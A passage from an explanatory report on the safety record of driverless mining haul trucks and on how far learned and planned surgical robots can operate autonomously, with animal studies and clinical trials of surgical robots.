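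Haight and Burgess-Limerick, however, report that truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine fell by more than 90%, from 590 per million hours in 2014 to 51 in 2018. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) repeat the figure in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*. Both reports take it from Pascoe and colleagues, who had not named the mine, so the 11% and the 90% come from the same study and cover the same mine and years.

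The 11% figure compares crewed with driverless trucks across the whole period, while the 90% figure compares the entire site, with both kinds of truck combined, in the first and last years. The 90% figure includes the effect of anything else that changed at Jimblebar, such as better roads, new traffic rules or different reporting habits. Replacing trucks that average 968 incidents with trucks that average 866 can't lower a site's rate by more than 11%. Something else must explain the rest of the fall, perhaps large improvements in the driverless trucks over the period.

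An error is also possible, because the study's figures contradict each other. The combined rate for the site was 589 in 2014, then 858, 724, 540 and finally 51. The five-year average must lie between the highest and lowest of these, yet Pascoe and colleagues give it as 921. They also report that driverless incidents increased as crewed ones declined. If even a fifth of the 432 driverless incidents happened in the last year, a rate of 51 would require about 1.7 million hours of driving that year, but the averages imply about 1.1 million hours for the whole study. Pascoe and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, so the 90% fall is too doubtful to use as a measure of what driverless trucks achieve. The 11% depends on the same uncertain hours. The near-disappearance of injuries is a more reliable finding, because no plausible correction to the hours would reverse a drop from 136 to three.

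A search for health and safety cases missed some incidents involving driverless trucks that Pascoe knew about. Staff had filed many of them under financial impact, presumably because nobody had been in the truck. Any comparison that counts only a company's safety reports could therefore make driverless trucks look safer than they are.

### What the companies' own figures add

BHP told investors in 2022 that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collisions than its mines without driverless trucks. Pascoe and colleagues' data show a similar difference, about 70%, in contact with other machines. AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to ‘eliminate’ fatalities* reports that BHP's chief technical officer, Laura Tyler, has also cited a 90% fall in near misses at Jimblebar and Newman that could have killed someone. This is separate from the other 90% figure and covers a much smaller class of events, at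 two locations.

Rio Tinto's driverless sites also had a lower rate of collision near misses, at 0.27 per million truck hours compared with 2.76 at its crewed sites. Jimblebar's crewed trucks had 968 incidents per million truck hours, so Rio Tinto is clearly counting much rarer and probably more serious events. Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, and its Australian mines may differ from its mines elsewhere in more than their trucks.

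These figures come from companies with an interest in the result, and the sites may not be comparable. But they fit the pattern in the independent study, where driverless trucks stop and stray often but serious conflicts with other vehicles become less common. Software that reserves each stretch of road for one truck should reduce these conflicts, because it prevents the misunderstandings that lead two drivers to enter the same junction at once.

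### The collisions of 2019

On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine reversed into a parked one at low speed. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system", according to *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident* (Burton, 2019). Haight and Burgess-Limerick doubt this and conclude that some kind of communication error must have occurred. By the account they cite, the truck stopped when it lost its wireless connection. When the connection returned, its lidar detected the truck behind it and it stayed still, but then it reversed anyway.

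About five weeks later, sudden heavy rain fell at Jimblebar. An empty driverless truck travelling at about 14 km/h lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one travelling at 27 km/h. Andrew Chaplyn, the state's director of mines safety, told the Australian transport magazine ATN that BHP had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather changed so quickly. The regulator ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place while it investigated. Mining Technology pointed out that the state's code of practice addressed heavy rain only with a general line about suspending work "during adverse weather".

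The Jimblebar collision shows the risk of relying on a controller to account for rain. An experienced driver notices rain, slows down and warns others by radio. The truck had traction control but couldn't recognise a wet road by its appearance, and the controller it depended on might be far away and unaware of the rain. Western Australia's regulator published summaries of 53 driverless truck incidents from January 2010 to May 2021, and ten involved a loss of traction on wet roads. In one, the truck braked hard after leaving its lane and slid another 20 metres. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that emergency braking may not have been the best response to a slide, even when a truck operated as designed. A similar collision between two driverless trucks followed another spell of rain in February 2020.

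Nobody was hurt in the accidents at Christmas Creek and Jimblebar because nobody was there. A 400-tonne truck travelling at 27 km/h has about 11 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly fifteen times as much as a two-tonne pickup at 100 km/h. In 2018, a driverless truck at another open pit slid from wet ground onto dry and rolled onto its cab side. The same year, lightning struck a driverless truck and burst a tyre, damaging the cab. Either accident could have killed a driver on board. But a sliding or reversing truck could also have hit an occupied vehicle.

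### Who is still in the way

Driverless trucks share their roads with people in pickups, water carts, graders and dozers. In 18 of the 53 incidents, a crewed vehicle entered the stretch of road that a driverless truck was about to use. Seven of those 18 ended in a collision.

One happened at Jimblebar in August 2014. A controller directed a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The turning loop existed in the control system, but the mine had put up no signs or markings at the junction, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not realise that the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The truck's response and the driver's were both reasonable given the information available to each, but the road layout in the control system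 no longer matched the one marked on the ground.

The screen in the crewed vehicle is supposed to prevent such surprises, but it contributed to several incidents. One driver misread a truck's position on it. Another was looking down at the screen, which was mounted between the front seats, when a truck made an emergency stop about four metres away. Drivers can also rely on the trucks too much. In January 2018, someone in a light vehicle drove through a junction less than ten metres in front of a turning truck, and neither stopped nor reported it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to brake, which could have been fatal on a wet road.

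Maintenance crews and operators who leave their cabs have even less protection. All three injuries in Pascoe and colleagues' data happened to people attending to trucks. One worker hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, another was injured when a truck's braking system engaged suddenly during a test, and a third put a hand into a lidar that seemed to have stopped but was still spinning. In a separate incident, two workers were about to take over stopped trucks when the trucks drove off, but neither worker was hurt.

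At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an excavator operator got out of the cab after the network failed. The connection came back while the operator was returning, and a driverless truck waiting to be loaded reversed into the excavator. The operator was unhurt. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, quotes the chief inspector of coal mines as saying the equipment had no defects. A truck at Christmas Creek also reversed into something after its connection returned. Mine staff told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the trucks' object detection is not effective in reverse, which is how a truck approaches an excavator or the edge of a dump.

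Taking drivers out of the trucks also moves work into the control room. One controller told Pascoe that each person looked after about 25 trucks on average, and described the work as relentless. In other control rooms, a researcher saw controllers go up to six hours without a break. An exhausted controller may be slower to impose a speed limit when it starts to rain, so the safety of people on the road depends partly on control room staffing.

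### Injuries and deaths up to late 2026

No published report up to late 2026 appears to describe a death caused by a haul truck driving itself, but accidents have continued. In August 2025, the union at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile said that one driverless truck had hit a mechanical shovel and another had overturned. The union reported no injuries but warned that people still maintain the roads around the trucks, according to Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*. BHP replied that nobody had been exposed to danger in the collision with the shovel.

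The absence of deaths is encouraging but hard to interpret, because haul-truck deaths are uncommon even with drivers. Western Australia had five fatal haul-truck accidents between 2000 and 2012, or about one every two and a half years across the state. Several years without a death at a handful of driverless mines could easily be luck. Minor injuries may also go unnoticed outside the companies, especially in countries that publish few incident records.

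Recent deaths involving crewed trucks give a better idea of what automation can and can't prevent. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* describes how a driver in Western Australia died in August 2018 after losing control of a loaded truck on a long downhill ramp. A *Fatality Alert* (2026) from the US mine safety agency MSHA reports that an American miner died on 6 July 2026 when the haul truck he was operating collided with another. With nobody in the cabs, neither accident would have killed a driver, even if the trucks had crashed in the same way.

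A haul truck and a light vehicle collided before dawn on 24 July 2026 at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing the light vehicle's passenger. The truck had a driver, who was uninjured, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026). Haul truck drivers are already fairly safe in collisions with light vehicles, so removing the driver would do little by itself to prevent this kind of death. A driverless truck would have to avoid the collision, or the mine would have to keep the two vehicles apart.

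Most early adopters separated driverless trucks from crewed ones, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that newer projects often run both on the same roads, partly because converting a large fleet takes years. At one such mine, the system treats crewed trucks as if they were driverless. Drivers can still misread a screen or forget to give way, as Jimblebar's drivers did 74 times during the study. Mixed fleets may therefore be less safe than the good record of separated fleets suggests.

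## How much of an operation can a robot carry out by itself?

By late 2026, robots had sewn bowel together in live pigs, clipped and cut the tubes of gallbladders from dead pigs, and cut off the appendixes of live rabbits, all without a surgeon steering the instruments. People still did much of the work around those steps. The earliest of these robots followed written rules, much as driverless haul trucks do, while the newer ones run learned policies.

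### Stitching to a plan

Axel Krieger, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, and his group developed the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which stitches two cut ends of bowel back together (anastomosis). In 2016 it did this in a live pig, but it needed a large incision and a lot of human guidance, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. In 2022 an improved version did the same in four live pigs by laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, in which a camera and long instruments enter the body through small cuts.

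Soft tissue is hard to plan for because it stretches and moves. To track it, STAR's engineers put markers on the bowel that show up in near-infrared light and built an endoscope (a camera that goes inside the body) that combined near-infrared and 3D imaging. The software used these images to work out the shape of the tissue and plan a row of stitches. A person approved the plan, and a hand-written program then took the robot through it step by step. For this reason, *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* places STAR at Level 3 on the surgical scale.

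*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that STAR was more consistent than expert surgeons in needle placement, stitch spacing and the amount of tissue in each stitch. But in live tests it placed 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. It was also slower than a human and had no failsafe to detect an error and redo the stitch, according to ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery*. Presumably the people watching had to catch the bad stitches. Using the same method for another operation would mean marking different tissue and writing a new plan.

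### Instructions in words

Krieger and colleagues next did without the markers and the written steps. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies to operate a da Vinci robot using ordinary colour video from the endoscope and two small cameras on the robot's wrists.

SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) controls the robot with two policies. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes in the five latest endoscope images and outputs the next step in words, such as "grab gallbladder", along with a flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself. If it does, the policy also outputs a correction, such as "move right arm to the right". The low-level policy combines the correction, or the step if no correction is needed, with the camera images and outputs about two seconds of arm movement. Because the instructions between the two policies are in ordinary language,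 a surgeon can read what the robot is about to do and overrule it by speaking.

To collect training data, people steered the robot through the procedure for about 17 hours on tissue from 34 pigs. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, reports roughly 16,000 short labelled demonstrations, while the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) reports about 18,000. In some of them, the person steering first missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers on purpose, then showed how to recover. These recordings gave the policy examples of recovery, which imitation learning otherwise tends to lack.

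Recovering from failed steps matters more as a procedure gets longer. In Kim and colleagues' 17-step procedure, a robot that completed each step 95% of the time and could never recover would finish about 42% of operations.

The team tested SRT-H ex vivo (on tissue removed from the body), using eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight without human correction, though it paused for people to load new clips and to swap the clip applier for scissors. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure. Each run took just over five minutes, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots could start performing surgeries on humans within 10 years*.

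The robot completed these runs even though its high-level policy regularly made mistakes. The policy chose the right next step 97% of the time and set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction, out of 18 possible kinds of movement, only 70% of the time. It made a decision every three seconds, or about a hundred in a five-minute run, so a 5% error rate would mean around five wrong flags per run. Most of these errors were presumably harmless because the policy made a new decision three seconds later. A new decision can correct the robot's movements while it is lining up a clip, but it can't undo a cut.

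Kim and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see what it contributed. The parts they removed were the corrective instructions, the wrist cameras and the extra training on language corrections collected while the robot was running. They also replaced the two levels with a single network that went straight from images to movement. They compared these versions on success, time and recovery from mistakes, and concluded that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering.

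In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance but took about 41% longer. For this test, the team had altered the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without affecting the tissue, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same gallbladders. The comparison therefore did not test whether the surgeon's or the robot's clips would have held.

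### The middle of a gallbladder removal

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon first cuts away fat and connective tissue until two tubes are clearly visible: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. The surgeon then puts three clips on the duct and cuts it, and does much the same with the artery, as *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* describes. The last step is to peel the gallbladder off the liver. SRT-H did only the clipping and cutting. People had already exposed the tubes, and freeing the gallbladder afterwards was not part of the robot's task.

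Tissue on a bench also lacks most of what makes this stage difficult in a patient, because it doesn't bleed or move with breathing. The team coloured some tissue with red dye to imitate blood and changed the robot's starting position, and SRT-H coped with both. But the dye didn't test whether the robot could handle bleeding that continues until someone stops it.

Eight successes are also too few to rule out regular failures, since a robot that failed one operation in ten would still complete eight in a row 43% of the time. Later tests found failures. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) compared the real robot with a simulator that generates video predicting the results of the policy's movements, using three of the SRT-H tasks and nine pig tissues. The two had almost identical success rates. Failures in the simulator included scissors missing the duct and the robot grabbing and cutting the wrong tube,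 which could be disastrous in a patient.

Krieger told The Robot Report that STAR was like a robot driving along a carefully mapped route, which is a fair comparison. He said SRT-H was like one that could "navigate any road, in any condition". That claim goes well beyond the evidence from eight gallbladders on a bench, although the new system did work without markers or a plan for each organ.

### Assistants in living animals

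Researchers have also tried learned policies in vivo (on a living animal or person), and most began with the jobs of a surgeon's assistant. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Long and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator and used them in a live animal in 2025. The policies held tissue out of the way, picked up gauze and applied clips. None of these tasks involved electrosurgery, in which an electric current cuts or seals tissue. The result shows that skills learned in simulation can carry over to living tissue, at least for short tasks. Yee and colleagues still regard the transfer as unreliable for tissue that changes shape, and they used their own simulator only to compare designs.

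Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, automated the robot's part in a longer task shared with a surgeon. The surgeon points at a spot on the bowel with an instrument. The robot grasps the bowel there, waits for the surgeon to grasp the other end, pulls the bowel straight and holds it taut while the surgeon works. The policy learned this from 120 demonstrations on a model abdomen. It used only the endoscope's images because, they note, there is often no room for the wrist cameras that SRT-H used.

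The team divided the task into five phases and gave the network a separate output section for each, with a classifier to select which section should dominate. The robot completed the task in 17 of 20 trials on the model, against 10 of 20 with the same kind of network without this arrangement. It also succeeded in 12 of 15 trials on bowel from dead pigs, which had not been used in training. In two of the three failures, the robot grasped two loops of bowel at once but still finished pulling.

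Mazza and colleagues have also run the policy in live pigs. They show two successful runs and report that others failed at the grasp, mainly because the policy couldn't estimate depth accurately enough. They have not yet published a success rate.

General-purpose robot models did much worse. Mazza and colleagues trained two vision-language-action models on the same bowel task, and neither completed it once in 20 trials. One moved erratically and dangerously against the tissue, and the other often started pulling before it had a secure grip. *SurgVLA-Bench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on eight simulated surgical tasks, with 50 attempts at each. The best picked up a piece of gauze 78% of the time, but no model picked up a needle in more than 10% of attempts or stopped a bleed in more than 2%.

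Mazza and colleagues blame a shortage of data, because a model with billions of parameters needs far more than 120 demonstrations. The pretrained excavator network described earlier did adapt quickly to new tasks, but it had been pretrained on hundreds of thousands of excavator demonstrations. The general-purpose models in these tests also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### An appendectomy in a live rabbit

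Yee and colleagues, most of them at Seoul National University or the company Rosota, went furthest in September 2026. They trained a policy to grasp a rabbit's appendix, lift it, bring up a second instrument and cut the appendix off with electrosurgery.

A da Vinci surgical robot records its instruments' movements as a by-product, but surgeons did about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations in a US hospital sample from 2012 to 2019 with hand-held instruments, whose movements are recorded only in the endoscope video. To address this shortage of data, the team built a small battery-powered logger that clips onto the shaft of an ordinary instrument. The instrument pivots where it enters the body, so it can only tilt in two directions, roll, and slide in and out. A motion sensor measures the angles, a light-based distance sensor measures the depth, and a magnetic sensor on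 the handle measures how far the jaws are open.

The sensors report with different delays. In the first version of the logger, depth readings lagged about a third of a second behind angle readings, so the recordings combined the current angle with an old depth. When the team corrected each sensor for its own delay, the depth error during movement fell from 2.69 to 1.36 millimetres. In simulation, a policy trained on the corrected recordings lifted the appendix without breaking a safety limit in 81% of runs, compared with 19% for a policy trained on the uncorrected recordings.

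The team recorded 533 attempts on two dead rabbits and used these attempts to choose the design. They then trained the final policy only on 849 usable demonstrations, 135 minutes in all, from four live rabbits. In each live rabbit, the surgeon rehearsed the cut many times without current and then cut the appendix once with it, so the policy learned what burning tissue looks like from four cuts at most.

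The policy takes an endoscope image and the roll, tilt and depth of both instruments, and plans the next 1.6 seconds of movement. Yee and colleagues left out how far the jaws were open because, with that information, the policy learned to keep closing them whenever they were already closing, whatever the camera showed.

### Why the most accurate policy was the most dangerous

The usual way to choose between policies is to measure their offline error, which is how far their output differs from what the surgeon did in recorded demonstrations. Yee and colleagues instead had each of 31 policy designs operate on a simulated rabbit abdomen 16 times. They counted a safety violation whenever an instrument's shaft strayed more than ten millimetres from its entry point, which happened when a policy pushed too hard against tissue or other surfaces.

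One test concerned the vision model that processes the camera images. The model had already been trained on general images, and the team could either keep its parameters fixed or retrain some of its blocks (groups of layers) on the surgical recordings.

| Blocks retrained | Offline error | Runs with a safety violation | Runs that reached and gripped the tissue safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
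| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

As the team retrained more of the model, offline error fell steadily, but the number of runs with violations rose from 1 of 16 to 11 of 16. Similarly, the policy trained on recordings without the delay correction had a lower offline error than the one trained on corrected recordings, but it could hardly lift the appendix.

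A likely explanation is that offline error is measured only on images from the surgeon's own path, and a vision model fitted closely to those images may perform badly on the unfamiliar images that follow a mistake. Whatever the cause, the policy with the lowest offline error was one of the most dangerous, so choosing by that measure would have been unsafe.

The team chose the design that most often reached and gripped the tissue without a violation, which had a single retrained block. Choosing by the fewest violations alone would also have been a poor method, because a policy that does nothing never breaks a limit. Each percentage is based on only 16 runs, so small differences mean little, but the rise from one violation to eleven is far too large to attribute to chance.

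### Losing track of the operation

The policy's input covers only a fifth of a second, too little to show whether it should be lifting the appendix or cutting it. The team therefore supplied the current phase separately. The four phases were approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, and cutting. The team had planned for a second network to identify the phase from the video.

The network that predicted the phase of the operation failed whenever the images changed. In the simulator, a version trained on the demonstration video cut the rate of safe, complete approaches from 81% to 25%. On a real robot with a dead rabbit, the network typically jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds. On the live rabbits, with a different endoscope from the one used in its training, it agreed with the surgeon about the phase on only 24.6% of the policy's steps, about the same as random guessing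 among four phases.

The surgeon therefore selected each phase by pressing a key. This is shared autonomy, because the robot carried out the movements and the surgeon decided when to move to the next phase. The surgeon's decisions included the most consequential one, when to start cutting.

### Three rabbits out of four

The team ran the policy on four other live rabbits in a single day, using two general-purpose robot arms. In each animal, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked their position and handed over control, and could take it back at any moment. The policy could not switch on the current by itself. It had to request the current twice in a row and strongly enough, with the jaws closed, the system armed and an operator's interlock released.

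| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed the appendectomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with the current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest shift at the entry point | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | None |
| Starting measurements within the range of the demonstrations | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not reported |

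In the three successes, the surgeon did not touch the instruments between the first approach and the final cut. All four animals survived the week of observation, and the team found no obvious abnormality in any of them. Yee and colleagues believe this was the first time a learned policy had used electrosurgery on a living animal.

The fourth run ended before the policy could do anything. At the handover, the left arm was in an awkward posture, where even a small movement of the instrument could require a large movement of the joints. Software that enforces the joints' limits stopped the arm before it touched any tissue, and the surgeon removed the appendix by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the arm's controller rather than the policy. That is accurate, but a hospital would use the whole system, which failed at one handover in four.

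The safety figures are good, though some are weaker evidence about the policy than they seem. Under the policy's control, the entry-point shift never came near the five-millimetre limit for stopping the robot, and every breach of that limit during the day happened while a person was steering the arms. The jaws were also closed whenever the current was on, but the controls would not have allowed current otherwise. The live evidence covers about 66 seconds of policy control in total.

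The study also gives a reason not to assume that SRT-H's ex vivo results would hold in a live pig. Once all the live recordings were available, training the policy on dead rabbits first barely changed its offline error (1.157 with that training, 1.173 without). Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for living tissue has to be trained on living tissue. They may be right, but their evidence here is partly the same offline error that misled them elsewhere, and they also changed the cutting instrument and the logger between the two sets of recordings.

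### Humanoids with a surgeon at the controls

The surgical robots that made headlines in July 2026 were much less autonomous. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes two gallbladder removals in live pigs using a small commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) noted directly below its headline that surgeons had controlled the robots remotely. Despite the headline, doctors were present. A senior surgeon steered the instruments from a console, and a surgeon or clinical fellow assisted at the table.

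The humanoid did roughly the parts of the operation that SRT-H had left out. Under the surgeon's control, it exposed the duct and artery and freed the gallbladder from the liver. People did the clipping by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot. That stage took about four minutes of the first operation, which lasted 56 minutes, and just over three minutes of the second, which lasted 32 minutes according to the study's total but 35 when its stages are added up. The part that SRT-H can do alone therefore took about a tenth of the working time or less, though it is among the most dangerous parts of the operation.

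The team completed both operations with the humanoid robot. In the second, some bile spilled and the liver bled slightly, and the surgeons dealt with both. They had to reposition or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second, and it sometimes overheated. In bench tests, the robot's instrument strayed about ten millimetres when tracing a circle 80 millimetres across, although it followed straight lines to within 1.3 millimetres. The four members of the surgical team who filled in a survey rated the robot's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5.

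The study tested whether a cheap, general-purpose machine can hold surgical instruments steadily enough, so its results don't show whether software can decide where to cut. Research on the two questions could be combined, since the rabbit study also used general-purpose arms and ordinary instruments.

### Has a learned policy operated on a person?

No report published up to late 2026 appears to describe a learned policy cutting, clipping or stitching a human patient, though a company or hospital could have used one this way without publishing it. Nordqvist reported in September 2026 that surgeons still control operations in hospitals (*Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). Some approved machines cut bone by themselves, but they follow a plan that a surgeon has accepted.

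In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on recordings of 21 complete knee replacements in patients, including scans, video of the operations and the tracked positions of the bones. The policy outputs short commands to move, align or cut, and a fixed rule blocks any cut until the saw is properly aligned. The team tested it only on an artificial knee, where it averaged 86% success over seven trials of the six standard cuts. Bone should be an easier material for such a policy than bowel, because it keeps its shape and a camera can track it precisely.

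Learned software will probably control the camera during surgery before it does any cutting. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* identifies keeping a clear view and holding tissue aside as natural tasks to automate first, because this relieves surgeons of routine work without replacing their judgement. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera throughout complete soft-tissue operations in vivo. Surgeons reported a lower workload than with a human assistant, and the view was consistently better. If such a system points the camera the wrong way, the surgeon can stop and wait for the view to return.

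Researchers quoted after the SRT-H tests thought automated surgery on people could be possible within ten years, Ukrainska Pravda reported, citing The Guardian. Work in living animals has since moved quickly. But no learned policy has yet had to handle serious bleeding in a published live test, and a surgeon would want to see one do so before letting it cut a patient.

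## What have surgical robots done for patients, and what harm has been reported?

No robot is known to have operated on a patient using a learned policy, so the evidence about patients comes from other systems. Most of it concerns robots steered by surgeons, like the da Vinci. Fewer trials cover machines that carry out a surgeon-approved plan on their own, such as robots that mill bone or remove prostate tissue with a jet of water. Navigation software, some of which now uses machine learning, shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the body or where to go next, but doesn't move anything itself.

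### Surgeon-steered robots and rectal cancer

Rectal cancer surgery is a good test of a steered robot because the operation is awkward. The rectum lies deep in the pelvis, close to nerves that control the bladder and sexual function. The surgeon has to remove it in one piece with the fatty tissue around it, and any cancer left at the edge can grow back. Conventional keyhole instruments are straight and rigid. The robot's instruments have wrists and its camera gives a 3D view, which should help in this operation if they help in any.

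The ROLARR trial randomised 471 patients to robotic or conventional keyhole surgery at 29 hospitals in ten countries between 2011 and 2014. Its main outcome was conversion, which means switching from keyhole surgery to opening the abdomen. Surgeons converted 19 of 236 robotic operations (8.1%) and 28 of 230 conventional ones (12.2%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.6 percentage points in the robot's favour to 1.4 points against it. Complications were similar in both groups, as were bladder and sexual function six months later. Robotic operations took 37.5 minutes longer on average. They also cost about $1,100 more, excluding the price of the robot, according to *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery*.

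ROLARR was too small to show that the robot makes no difference, though it is often cited as showing this. Its planners expected surgeons to convert 25% of conventional operations to open surgery, and wanted to detect a halving of that rate. The surgeons converted far fewer conventional operations than expected, which left few conversions to compare. They also had less practice with the robot, having done a median of 50 robotic operations before the trial and 91 conventional ones.

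REAL, a later Chinese trial, was larger and followed patients for longer. *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer* reports that the trial randomised 1,240 people with cancer in the middle or lower rectum and analysed 1,171. The main outcome was recurrence in or near the original site within three years, which occurred in 1.6% of patients after robotic surgery (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 2.6%) and 4.0% after conventional surgery (2.4% to 5.6%), according to the European Society of Coloproctology's summary, *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026). On those figures, about 42 patients would need robotic surgery to prevent one recurrence.

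The size of the benefit is uncertain. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast recurrences accumulated in the two groups, was 0.45, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.92. The robot may therefore have cut the recurrence rate by as little as 8% or as much as 78%. After three years, 87.2% of patients in the robotic group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 83.4% in the other group. Overall survival was 94.7% against 93.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

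Patients in the robotic group also reported better bladder, bowel and sexual function in the months after surgery, and some of these differences lasted a year. This evidence is weaker than the recurrence figures because it comes from questionnaires, and patients who know that a robot operated on them may answer more favourably.

The results of REAL and ROLARR conflict less than they seem to. REAL excluded tumours in the upper rectum, where a robot offers less benefit, and included only surgeons who had completed their learning curve on the robot. These surgeons were also highly skilled with conventional instruments, converting only 3.9% of conventional operations and 1.7% of robotic ones to open surgery, according to *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer*. REAL therefore measures the robot's benefit when experts use it. A hospital whose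 surgeons are still learning should probably expect results closer to ROLARR's.

In *Resection quality and oncologic outcomes after robotic versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision*, Gosavi, Smith and colleagues (2026) pooled four trials of middle and lower rectal cancer with 1,952 patients. Surgeons left cancer within a millimetre of the cut edge in 39 of every 1,000 patients operated on with the robot and 66 of every 1,000 operated on without it (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.38 to 0.87). Complications after the operation were slightly more common with the robot, at 222 per 1,000 compared with 204, but the interval was wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. The pooled result is only partly independent of REAL, which supplied 60% of the patients and 77% of those in the recurrence analysis. All four trials took place in China or South Korea.

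Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão (2026), in *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*, conclude that the robot should be the preferred keyhole method for rectal cancer in experienced centres. They cite a Spanish study that found it good value at about €920 extra per operation. They also concede that such trials compare expert surgeons using two sets of tools, and that nobody can fully separate the surgeon's contribution from the robot's.

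That concession matters when extending these results to learned policies. The robot's benefit presumably came from its wrists and camera. A learned policy could use both, but it would replace the surgeon's judgement, which neither ROLARR nor REAL varied.

### Robots that carry out an approved plan

Bone-milling robots are a closer comparison, because they cut without anyone holding the tool. The oldest well-known one is ROBODOC, a forerunner of the bone-milling machine that Lee and colleagues place at Level 3. The surgeon plans the implant's position on a scan, the team fixes the bone in place, and the robot mills the bone to the planned shape.

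Long-term studies have consistently found no clinical advantage for robotic over conventional knee replacement. Song, Seon and Lee, in *Robot assisted versus Conventional Total Knee Arthroplasty*, followed 155 patients from a randomised trial for more than ten years. Fewer of the robotic knees had a leg axis well off the intended line, but the two groups had similar clinical scores, complications and implant survival. *Robot-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty Does Not Improve Long-Term Clinical and Radiologic Outcomes* compared 84 ROBODOC knees with 79 conventional ones after nearly 11 years on average and found no improvement in either kind of outcome. This comparison was retrospective, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

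After another randomised trial, *Does Robotic-assisted TKA Result in Better Outcome Scores or Long-Term Survivorship* (2020), the investigators declined to recommend widespread use of the robot because it added time and expense.

So the robot cut more accurately, but patients did not measurably benefit. There may have been little room for improvement, since 98.5% of conventional implants had survived in one long-term comparison, against 98.8% of robotic ones. A few degrees of misalignment may also affect a knee less than engineers assumed. Many studies show only that a robot follows its plan more accurately, which does not establish that patients benefit.

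Early results in hips were worse. In a German trial published in 2003, Honl and colleagues randomised 154 patients to ROBODOC or to surgery by hand. The robotic system failed in 13 of 74 operations, which the surgeons finished by hand. Among the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed, 18% later dislocated the new hip, compared with 4% of the manual group. Eight of the 61 needed another operation for repeated dislocation or a severe limp, and surgeons found a torn tendon in a muscle that steadies the hip in all eight. The plan specified the shape of the cavity in the bone, but cutting it accurately did not protect the muscle beside it.

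Waterjet surgery for an enlarged prostate has a better record. The surgeon marks on an ultrasound image which tissue to remove, and the machine moves a high-pressure water jet along that outline while the surgeon watches. In the WATER trial, published in 2018, Gilling and colleagues randomised 181 men to this procedure or the standard one, in which a surgeon cuts the tissue away with an electrified loop. After six months, urinary symptoms had fallen by 16.9 points on a 35-point scale with the waterjet and by 15.1 with the loop. This met the trial's aim of showing that the waterjet was no worse than the loop.

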